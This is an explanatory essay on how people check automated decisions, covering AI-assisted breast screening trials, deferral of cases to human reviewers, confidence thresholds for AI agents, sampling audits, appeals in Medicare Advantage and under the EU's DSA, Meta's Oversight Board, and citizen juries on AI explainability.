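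Scarcity in effect raises *c*, because each review costs £5 in wages and also takes a place in the queue that another claim could have had. After wages, that place is worth £5 when staff can review 1,500 claims and £95 when they can review 800. If some reviews take longer than others, the agency should rank claims by the harm prevented per minute of review.

Whether a case is worth sending to a human reviewer can change by the hour. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models an AI system backed by a limited number of experts, in which the drawback of deferring a case depends on the state of the system. A claim worth passing on during a quiet morning may not be worth adding to a queue of 300. Deciding this way makes good use of reviewers, but two people with identical claims may get different treatment because they applied on different days, which a public agency might find hard to defend.

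Engineers can also have software learn the rule from data, an approach known as *learning to defer*. In the standard versions, by Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), the software learns to make predictions while also learning which cases to hand over. Training can then focus on the cases the software will keep, since it doesn't need to be good at those that people handle well.

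According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most methods for dividing cases between people and machines learn from a fixed set of past cases that contains both the right answers and the experts' decisions. But an employer, for example, rarely finds out whether it was right to reject an applicant. A system that keeps learning after launch has a similar problem. People give it feedback only on the cases it passes to them, so it learns little about cases where it was confident but wrong.

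### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Breast screening is the best-tested example of a hybrid model. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either flags it, a consensus or arbitration process usually decides whether to call the woman back, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on healthy women.

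The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. A radiologist therefore still read every mammogram, and the software determined only whether a second radiologist read it too.

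The software also helped with the reading. Radiologists could see every score. For scores of 8 to 10, the software marked suspicious areas, which they looked at after reading the image without the marks. They had instructions to call back the women in the riskiest 1% unless the software had obviously raised a false alarm.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported interim results for the first 80,000 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. At the researchers' assumed rate of 50 readings an hour, this would save about 740 hours, though they did not measure the time saved. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

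The software sorted the women very effectively:

| Risk score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Finding more cancers is not always an improvement, because some would never have harmed the woman. The AI group had 60 *in situ* cancers, compared with 38 in the control group. These cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue, and some never do. The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last one. If single reading had led radiologists to miss dangerous tumours, many should have appeared as interval cancers.

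*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate at most 20% higher, so the trial met its safety limit, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

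The evidence is unusually strong for a study of human oversight because the trial randomly assigned real patients and followed them for a long time. But it took place at one centre with one AI product, and nearly all the radiologists were experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received treatment they didn't need. It also tested the risk scores, the marks and the reading rule together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

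### Clearing mammograms without a radiologist

In the AI group, about two-thirds of all readings were for women with scores of 1 to 7. At 50 readings an hour, radiologists spent roughly 100 hours on these readings for each cancer they found. A health service short of radiologists might reasonably let the software clear these women without a radiologist.

It would probably miss some or all of the six cancers. Radiologists also knew about symptoms, which software that reads only the image cannot take into account. About a quarter of the women with scores of 1 to 9 whom they called back had reported one, such as a lump.

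A Spanish trial tested this bolder design on 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. Radiologists read the mammograms in the standard way, while in a parallel procedure the software cleared the low-risk women by itself, according to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer. In the second procedure, radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cancer detection rose by 15% and the number of women called back rose by nearly as much. The software also helped radiologists with the mammograms they did read, which is probably how the procedure found more cancers with far fewer readings.

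The same AI software can save work or find more cancers, depending on how a screening programme uses it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* compared several arrangements. In modelling, using AI as the second reader for some of the mammograms would have cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that standard double reading found. A more cautious version would have cut the workload by 37% and missed none. In live use, adding AI as an extra reader found more cancers but increased the workload by 6% and callbacks by 11.3%.

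*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, found that sorting mammograms by risk consistently halves radiologists' workload. But replacing the second radiologist with AI may just move the work to arbitration, because someone has to settle every disagreement between the AI and the remaining radiologist.

### Errors that never reach a reviewer

How well a hybrid model sorts cases between people and machines limits how safe it can be. In the benefits example, the machine makes 70 mistakes in the high-confidence band, or 18% of the errors that remain after the split. Even skilled reviewers cannot catch these mistakes, because they never see the claims.

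Mammography software has a similar weakness. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But it did no better on interval cancers, which they had missed, giving the top score to 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. Some interval cancers are invisible or don't yet exist at the time of screening, so no software could flag them all. Still, under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had one reader instead of two.

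Sorting also leaves reviewers with harder cases, so their error rate rises even though their skill hasn't changed. The agency's staff would get 5.2% of claims wrong if they handled all 10,000, but 10.3% if they handled only the 3,000 that the machine passes on. A manager who didn't allow for this might blame the staff or budget too little time for each review.

A caseload with more errors in it can also help reviewers, because it weakens the low-prevalence effect. Lång and colleagues wanted to use this effect, and expected radiologists who knew a woman's risk score to be more alert with high-risk mammograms and less likely to raise false alarms with low-risk ones. But a radiologist who knows that a mammogram is low-risk might barely look at it. The trial's overall results are reassuring on this point, though Lång and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might come to rely on the scores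 more heavily over the years.

Changes in the data can make the sorting of cases unreliable without anyone noticing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an independent test of a sepsis warning model already in use in hospitals. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model rated the patient with sepsis as riskier 63% of the time, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

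Suppose the benefits agency starts to receive a new kind of claim that the machine misreads with high confidence, and the error rate in the top band rises from 1% to 5%. Total wrong decisions rise from 380 to 660, but the reviewers' queue stays the same length and contains the same kinds of claim. Under the deferral rule, people should now decide the top band too, but the agency can discover this only by checking some of the claims the machine has settled.

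### Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions

If a person takes the case, it is not obvious that they should see the machine's answer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 radiologists who assessed past patients' chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image. At other times they also saw an AI's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI did not have the history, which included the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results.

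Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each diagnosis with the combined opinion of five highly experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Showing participants the clinical history improved their average accuracy, but showing them the AI's predictions did not.

The radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's predictions. The radiologists became more accurate when those predictions were confident but less accurate when they were uncertain. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly could not have lost accuracy, because they could always disregard the extra information.

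Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment, which alone would only have made the advice less useful. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, when both came largely from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the radiologist's estimate to 80%, or odds of four to one. The AI also gives 80%. If its estimate were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to one and the radiologist should be 94% sure. But if the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, the radiologist should stay at 80%.

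The researchers calculated the best way to assign cases based on the AI's prediction. Most cases went either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few went to a radiologist with AI. If radiologists had combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment correctly, many more cases would have gone to radiologists with AI, so training them to do this could change the best division. The calculation uses data from the experiment, and nobody has yet tried this division on patients. An AI that could read the clinical history would reduce the radiologists' advantage.

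MASAI's radiologists saw the AI's scores and did well. One possible reason is that about three-quarters of the women had scores of 1 to 7, a range in which the AI's assessment was clear and nearly always right. Agarwal and colleagues found that advice helps when the AI is confident. MASAI also didn't test whether the same radiologist reads better with the scores or without them, because it compared one or two readers who had AI with two who didn't.

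In the ScreenTrustCAD study, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram the AI scored above a set risk level went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers found this better than conventional double reading. It keeps the three opinions independent until the meeting, but it adds work.

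### How much review an AI agent needs

Firms that use AI agents face the same sorting problem, and it determines how many people they must employ. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It also gave its confidence in the answer. Audits below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose each system's threshold using half the audits and tested it on the other half.

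The reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

where *s* is the share of audits accepted without review, *a* is the agent's accuracy on those, and *h* is the share of reviewed audits that the clinician gets right.

Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To show with statistical confidence that at least 76% of the final answers would be right, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. In the earlier example of a firm that makes a million decisions a day, using GPT-5.4 would require 800 more reviewers on duty.

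Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Based on the published figures, about 84% of the answers accepted without review were right for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so a firm can't infer one from the other.

Confidence scores can be accurate on average and still be useless for deciding which cases people should review. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a code-reviewing agent that reports about 70% confidence in everything. If it is right 70% of the time, it is well calibrated, but nobody can tell from the scores which findings to check. An agent that is overconfident about every finding can still be useful if its wrong answers tend to get lower scores, because people can then review the least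 confident half.

Some systems in the clinical test gave confidence scores that were nearly useless for deciding which audits people should review. Google's Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of audits. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold met the researchers' requirement unless people reviewed every audit.

The review percentages are rough because confidence comes in steps. Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 percentage points. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 might also be different at another target.

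A target of 76% is low, since it allows nearly one wrong answer in four. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of audits, but that figure largely reflects the study's assumptions. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the audits right, without having any clinicians review them, and chose thresholds with a five-point safety margin. A target of 85% therefore required 90% accuracy on the first half of the audits, the most that clinicians could achieve under that assumption.

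The assumption of 90% accuracy may be generous, because clinicians would review the audits that the agent found hardest, and the experiments on reviewers give little reason to expect so few mistakes. The researchers calculated that to meet the 76% target, reviewers would have to get at least 67.7% of their audits right with Sonnet 5 and at least 80.5% with GPT-5.4. A system can therefore meet the target with fewer and less accurate reviewers when the agent's confidence scores are more informative.

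## Checking samples and hearing appeals after the decision

The benefits agency in the earlier example lets a machine settle 7,000 high-confidence claims that no person reads. To find out whether the machine still gets them right, staff can run a sampling audit, in which they decide some of the claims again. The agency chooses which cases to audit, while the people affected choose which to appeal.

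### How many cases to check

Suppose a system gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong, and an auditor checks *n* of them at random. Each case has a 1 − *p* chance of being correct, so the chance that all *n* are correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an error occurs in one case in 1,000, an auditor who checks 100 cases has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and one who checks 1,000 has a 63% chance. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 checks. In general, the number needed is roughly three divided by the error rate. An auditor who finds no errors in 3,000 cases can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about one in 1,000, but can't conclude that it is zero.

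The formula doesn't include the total number of decisions, so reviewers who check 3,000 random decisions learn almost as much about a system that makes a million decisions a day as about one that makes 50,000. At three minutes each, the checks take 150 hours, while reviewing all one million decisions would take 50,000 hours.

The agency can't decide whether to stop the machine from a single error, so it needs to estimate the error rate. Suppose it checks 400 of the 7,000 claims. It should find about four mistakes at the machine's usual error rate of 1%, or about 20 if a new kind of claim has pushed the rate up to 5%. The agency could decide in advance to halt automatic decisions if it finds ten or more. This rule would halt the machine less than 1% of the time at the usual error rate and more than 99% of the time at the 5% rate. At £5 a review, the audit costs £2,000, while the fault causes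 280 extra wrong decisions and £140,000 of harm. Smaller increases are much harder to detect. If the error rate had only doubled to 2%, the rule would halt the machine little more than a quarter of the time.

All this assumes that auditors recognise an error when they see one and never object to a correct decision. Consider the reviewers described earlier, who detect 60% of errors and wrongly object to 5% of correct decisions. If 1% of decisions are wrong, they will object to 5.55% of the cases they see, and the agency will think the system is more than five times worse than it is. The agency can correct for this if it has measured the auditors' detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f* on cases with known answers:

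estimated error rate = (share objected to − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Here the correction gives (5.55 − 5) / (60 − 5), or 1%. But when errors are rare, a small mistake about the false alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the true false alarm rate were 5.5% and the agency believed it was 5%, its estimate would be 1.9% instead of 1%. Auditors therefore need more time per case than ordinary reviewers, and should preferably decide each case without seeing the machine's answer.

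Meta estimates how common rule-breaking material is on Facebook and Instagram by having reviewers label samples. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. Someone who saw only the two figures would probably conclude that such material had become more common.

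### Small groups need their own samples

A system can have a low overall error rate and still make many mistakes about one group. Suppose 140 of the agency's 7,000 high-confidence claims come from self-employed people, and the machine gets 20% of these wrong but only 1% of the others. The overall error rate is 1.4%. A random sample of 400 claims would include about eight from self-employed people, and there is a 17% chance that the machine got all eight right. Even if the auditors found one or two errors, they might well attribute them to chance.

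If the agency instead draws 50 claims from the self-employed group, it should find about ten errors, which would be hard to miss. To get 50 such claims by sampling from all claims, it would have to check about 2,500.

The agency then has to weight the results. If it checks 50 self-employed claims and 350 others, it should find about ten errors in the small group and three or four in the large one. Dividing the total number of errors by 400 gives an error rate of 3.4%, which is too high because self-employed people make up a much larger share of the sample than of the caseload. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all claims gives the correct rate of 1.4%.

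Sampling each group separately takes many checks when errors are rare. To rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 in each of ten large groups, an auditor needs about 30,000 checks, because checking 3,000 decisions in one group doesn't show the error rate in another. Auditors can also sample only the groups they have thought of and can identify. An employer that doesn't record applicants' ethnicity can't draw a sample by ethnicity.

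### Random and risk-based selection

An auditor who wants to find as many errors as possible should look where errors are likely, such as among decisions the machine made with low confidence. Suppose the agency's machine decides all 10,000 claims alone and gets 620 wrong. A random sample of 400 would turn up about 25 errors. If the auditors took all 400 from the 1,000 low-confidence claims, where the machine is wrong 35% of the time, they would find about 140.

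The second sample is much better for correcting mistakes, because risk-based selection finds more of the errors that someone already suspects. But its 35% error rate is nearly six times the machine's real rate, and auditors who checked only low-confidence claims would never discover a fault that made the machine give wrong decisions with high confidence.

The agency can get some of both benefits by giving every claim a known chance of selection and making that chance higher for risky claims. If it checks 20% of the low-confidence claims and 2% of the rest, or 380 in all, each error found in the first group counts as five and each error found in the second counts as 50. On average the auditors would find 70 errors in the first group and 5.4 in the second, which gives 350 + 270 = 620, the right total. But the second part of the estimate is based on about five errors, so finding one more or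 one fewer changes the total by 50.

None of these designs does much directly for the people affected. If the machine gets 70 of the 7,000 high-confidence claims wrong, a random sample of 400 will include about four of them, and the other 66 people will hear nothing. For much the same reason, the UK regulator doesn't count spot checks as human involvement in the unchecked decisions. The agency can sometimes help the others by tracing the cause. If the four errors all came from misread payslips, it can find and reopen every claim with that kind of payslip. If the errors have nothing in common, the other 66 people will have to appeal.

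### Appeals as a filter

An appeal corrects a mistake only if the person finds out about the decision, files an objection, and reaches a reviewer who is willing and able to change it. If 80% of wrongly refused people learn enough to object, a quarter of those file, and reviewers reverse 80% of those refusals, appeals correct 16% of wrong refusals. Hardly anyone appeals against a payment they should not have received, so appeals rarely correct those errors. If the agency changes one decision but leaves the software as it was, the next person with the same circumstances will get the same wrong answer.

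The share of appeals that succeed does not measure the system's error rate. The table shows why, using two systems that each refuse 10,000 people and assuming that reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 400 (40%) | 400 (8%) |
| Correctly refused people who appeal | 100 (1%) | 100 (2%) |
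| Appeals that succeed | 400 of 500 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

Both systems receive 500 appeals and reverse 80% of them, although system B makes five times as many wrong refusals as system A. Studying the appeals further would not reveal this difference. But an auditor who checked 100 random unappealed refusals from each system would find about six errors in system A and 48 in system B.

### Medicare Advantage

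American health insurance is a real case with similar numbers. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the government's insurance for older and disabled people. They often require *prior authorization*, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, the insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals appealed.

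About 380,000 refusals, or 9% of the total, were overturned on appeal. Another 3.6 million were never appealed, so the appeals can't show how many of those were wrong. The insurers' overall error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

Even the 9% doesn't measure only bad judgment, because some of the original requests may have lacked paperwork that the doctor supplied on appeal. Either cause can delay the patient's treatment.

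Many people with good cases may not appeal. The share of refusals that patients or doctors appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet KFF found that more than eight in ten appeals succeeded throughout that period. If everyone with a strong case had already been appealing in 2019, the extra appeals should have been weaker and the success rate lower. Other things changed over those years, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

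The figures also vary widely between insurers. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of refusals, while CVS members appealed 19.9%. Appeals succeeded 51% of the time at Kaiser and 95.5% of the time at Centene. In the government's own Medicare programme, which requires prior authorization for far fewer services, 28.7% of appeals succeeded in 2022.

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients' families allege that UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, used an algorithm's estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. Its subsidiary naviHealth used the algorithm, nH Predict, to estimate how long patients would need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The families put the algorithm's error rate at over 90%, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and allege that only about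 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and doesn't make coverage decisions, which follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed.

The 90% figure does not support the claim about the error rate. If 0.2% of 100,000 refused patients appealed and 90% of them won, that would prove 180 refusals wrong and leave 99,800 unexamined. It also wouldn't show whether the algorithm or a member of staff had made the mistake. With so few appeals, though, UnitedHealth couldn't cite the lack of complaints as evidence that its refusals were sound. KFF's figures don't help either side much, because the government has not collected them by type of service, so nobody can separate nursing care from everything else. UnitedHealth refused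 12.8% of requests, the largest share of any large insurer in the analysis, but it also required approval less often than most.

### Social media appeals in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users the right to challenge what online platforms do to their posts and accounts. A platform must tell users when it restricts them and how they can object. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also appeal, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Appeals can therefore reveal both wrong removals and posts wrongly left up, whereas Medicare patients appeal only refusals.

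Users can complain to the platform itself. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions this way in two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. No outside body could have handled that volume. But the platforms were reviewing their own work, and the 30% has the same selection problem as any other reversal rate, because users choose which decisions to appeal.

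A user can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, with or without complaining to the platform first. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform must engage with the ruling in good faith but does not have to follow it. These bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. They reviewed roughly one dispute for every 23,000 internal appeals, assuming those appeals arrived at a steady rate.

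Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a detailed account of one such body. Its staff ask the platform for the disputed post and compare the decision with the platform's own rules. If the platform doesn't send the post within 30 days, they may issue a "default decision" in the user's favour. Between April 2025 and March 2026 the centre made more than 10,200 decisions:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
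| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the platform after seeing the post | 1,193 | 12% |
| Disagreed with the platform after seeing the post | 1,714 | 17% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Users therefore won 88% of the time, but in most of those wins nobody had looked at the post. The centre's staff disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases they could examine. Almost half of these cases were about posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up, and in those the centre disagreed 70% of the time. Organised user groups also file many of the disputes, so the 59% depends heavily on which groups know about the centre and what they object to.

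Account suspensions are the worst-served category. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but got the relevant post in fewer than 150. Platforms said they couldn't find the post or sent something else, such as the user's profile text. In the cases it could examine, the centre disagreed with the platform only about a third of the time.

A ruling in the user's favour often doesn't change what the platform does. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok treated the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. These figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. The share of complainants who got what they wanted was 69% at TikTok and below 7% at Meta. The paper's authors work for User Rights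 or for a company that sells moderation software, and both employers would gain if platforms took the rulings more seriously, but the gap between TikTok and Meta is too large to explain that way. Appeals Centre Europe, where over 80% of eligible disputes are about Facebook or Instagram, says it doesn't get consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions.

The Commission has made preliminary findings about the platforms' reporting and appeals systems. A note by the law firm RPC, *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), says that shortcomings could lead to fines of up to 6% of global revenue.

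### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta also has its own appeal body, the Oversight Board, which it announced in 2018 after years of criticism over what it removed and what it left up. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its members are experts, including academics and former journalists, unlike the lay people who sit on citizen panels. Meta must comply with their decisions on whether a particular post stays up or comes down. They can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and software. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly within 60 days but may refuse them.

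The Board hears almost none of the cases people send it. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Meta itself receives far more appeals, including more than 7 million in February 2024 alone over posts it had removed under its hate speech rules. The Board's binding decisions therefore directly affect very few people, and its wider value depends on whether those few cases lead Meta to change how it decides the rest.

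Appeals have sometimes led to wider fixes. Meta keeps a bank of images that its reviewers have found to break the rules, and software removes every new copy. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, so the software removed it wherever it appeared. The Oversight Board urged Meta to recheck any image whose removal users often appealed successfully. The Board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, reports that Meta then set up a team to manage the bank and a way to detect sudden surges of content wrongly added to it. The appeals served as a risk-based audit here, because repeated successful appeals about the same image point to a fault in the system.

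In another case, Meta's software was removing posts that showed breast cancer symptoms. After the Board objected, Meta introduced a new classifier. In one 28-day period, it sent an extra 1,000 such posts to human reviewers instead of removing them.

How often Meta follows the Board's advice depends on what one counts. The five-year review says that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report gives a similar figure, 74%, but includes recommendations that are still in progress and ones that Meta describes as things it already does. Its breakdown from August 2025 is much less flattering:

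| Status of recommendation | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after studying feasibility | 46 |
| Meta left out or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

By this count, outsiders can confirm that Meta fully carried out 19% of the recommendations, or 34% including those it partly carried out. Meta may have completed others without publishing proof, and some of the progress will presumably turn into results. But the 75% figure overstates what Meta has demonstrably done.

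Evidence that the changes helped users is even weaker. Meta used to remove many posts that contained the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", near the name of a person it considered dangerous. After Meta relaxed this rule on the Board's advice, the Board's data team found a 19.5% rise in daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. But events in the Middle East could easily have changed how often people used the word between the two periods. The figure also doesn't show how many of the additional posts Meta should have allowed.

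The Oversight Board has some protection from Meta, which pays for it through a trust and can't take back money already committed. But Meta decides whether to add more, and in May 2026 it provided $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Meta also controls much of the information the Board needs, and the Board says it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

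Until recently, the Board did not review decisions to disable whole accounts. Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza* describes the Board's first such case, a pilot decided in June 2026. The Board agreed that Meta was right to ban an Instagram user with 70,000 followers who had threatened a journalist, but criticised the process as opaque and inconsistent. More than 750 people sent comments, many complaining of automated bans with no explanation or way to appeal. The Board recommended that Meta let banned users explain themselves in writing and tell them when AI played a part in a penalty. It is unclear whether Meta will make major changes.

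An appeal body can depend on sampling to judge how widespread a mistake is. After finding that Meta had wrongly removed several American posts about abortion, the Board asked it to publish regularly the data it uses to assess how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement. Meta has not done so. Without that data, the Board knows that Meta got those posts wrong but cannot tell whether such mistakes are common.

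## Citizen panels and review boards

Auditors and appeal reviewers check decisions against existing rules, but someone also has to choose the rules. In the Dane County bail trial, whether the judge or the algorithm did better depended on how harmful an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a release that ends in a new arrest. Accuracy data can't show how to weigh these harms. Officials and software developers usually make such judgments themselves, sometimes without realising it, but some governments, regulators and researchers have asked members of the public instead.

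Citizen panels and standing review boards do different jobs. A *citizen panel*, also called a citizens' jury or assembly, is a group of lay people, usually chosen by lot, who learn about a question, deliberate and make recommendations. It meets for a few days or weekends and then disbands. A *standing review board* is permanent, includes some lay or community members, and examines systems or cases as they arise. For example, a panel might advise a police force on how many false alarms to accept from a tool that predicts violence, while a board might read the plans for one such tool and advise the force to drop it. Meta's Oversight Board is also permanent, but its members are experts.

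### Two British juries on explanations

In February 2019, two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each spent five days considering whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that makes it less accurate. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, and a health research centre funded the juries. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes each step.

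The organisers advertised for jurors, mainly on a job website, and 451 people applied. They chose 36 by *stratified sampling*, which means filling quotas so that a group resembles the population. The quotas covered age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and comfort with automated decisions. Telephone interviews screened out applicants with special knowledge or a personal interest in the outcome. Each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses, a total of £18,900 for both juries before the cost of venues, facilitators and witnesses.

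The jurors then heard expert witnesses, some neutral and others arguing for a position. Three independent overseers had checked all the material for bias. The jurors considered four uses of AI, choosing among three systems for each. They listed the advantages and drawbacks in small groups, then voted anonymously. The table shows the combined votes.

| Use of AI | Full explanation, less accurate than an expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
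| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors reasoned that a stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. They also doubted that a job always has one best candidate, so accuracy mattered less to them in hiring. In criminal justice they worried more about biased data, and many wanted an explanation that could start a conversation with the offender.

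These jurors raised several of the problems that specialists work on, though a common objection to such panels is that lay people can't understand the technology. They pointed out that kidney transplant data contain little information about sicker patients who might have benefited, because those patients never received a kidney. This is the selective labels problem, which also complicates research on bail. The jurors also worried that doctors would rely too heavily on the system and lose their skills.

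The juries' conclusions are less reliable than their reasoning. The witnesses on healthcare included a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker who supported people after strokes, but the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who might use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff, rather than people the systems would judge. Jurors might have cared more about accuracy in hiring if they had heard from a good applicant whom a tool had wrongly rejected. The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to create a clear dilemma, although a simple, explainable system is sometimes as accurate as a complex one.

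The regulator held two juries with the same programme, so it could check whether the result depended on who the jurors were. The two juries voted similarly on three of the four uses. On recruitment, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle option, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three. If the regulator had held only the Coventry jury, it might have concluded that the public had a clear preference.

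The study gives less evidence on whether the testimony changed anyone's mind. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improve. After they heard the witnesses and discussed the medical uses, more than 30 chose the unexplained system for each one. But the two questions were different, and a juror could, without contradiction, dislike automation in general and still want the most accurate stroke diagnosis.

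### How well a small group represents the public

Quotas make a panel resemble the population only in the characteristics the organisers choose. Suppose 2% of people have had a benefit wrongly stopped by a computer system, and the organisers have no quota for them. A randomly chosen panel of 18 people has a 70% chance of including none of them. The chance is 48% for a panel of 36 and 5% for a panel of 150. If the panel is reviewing benefit decisions, the organisers would do better to invite such people deliberately, as witnesses or members, than to rely on random selection.

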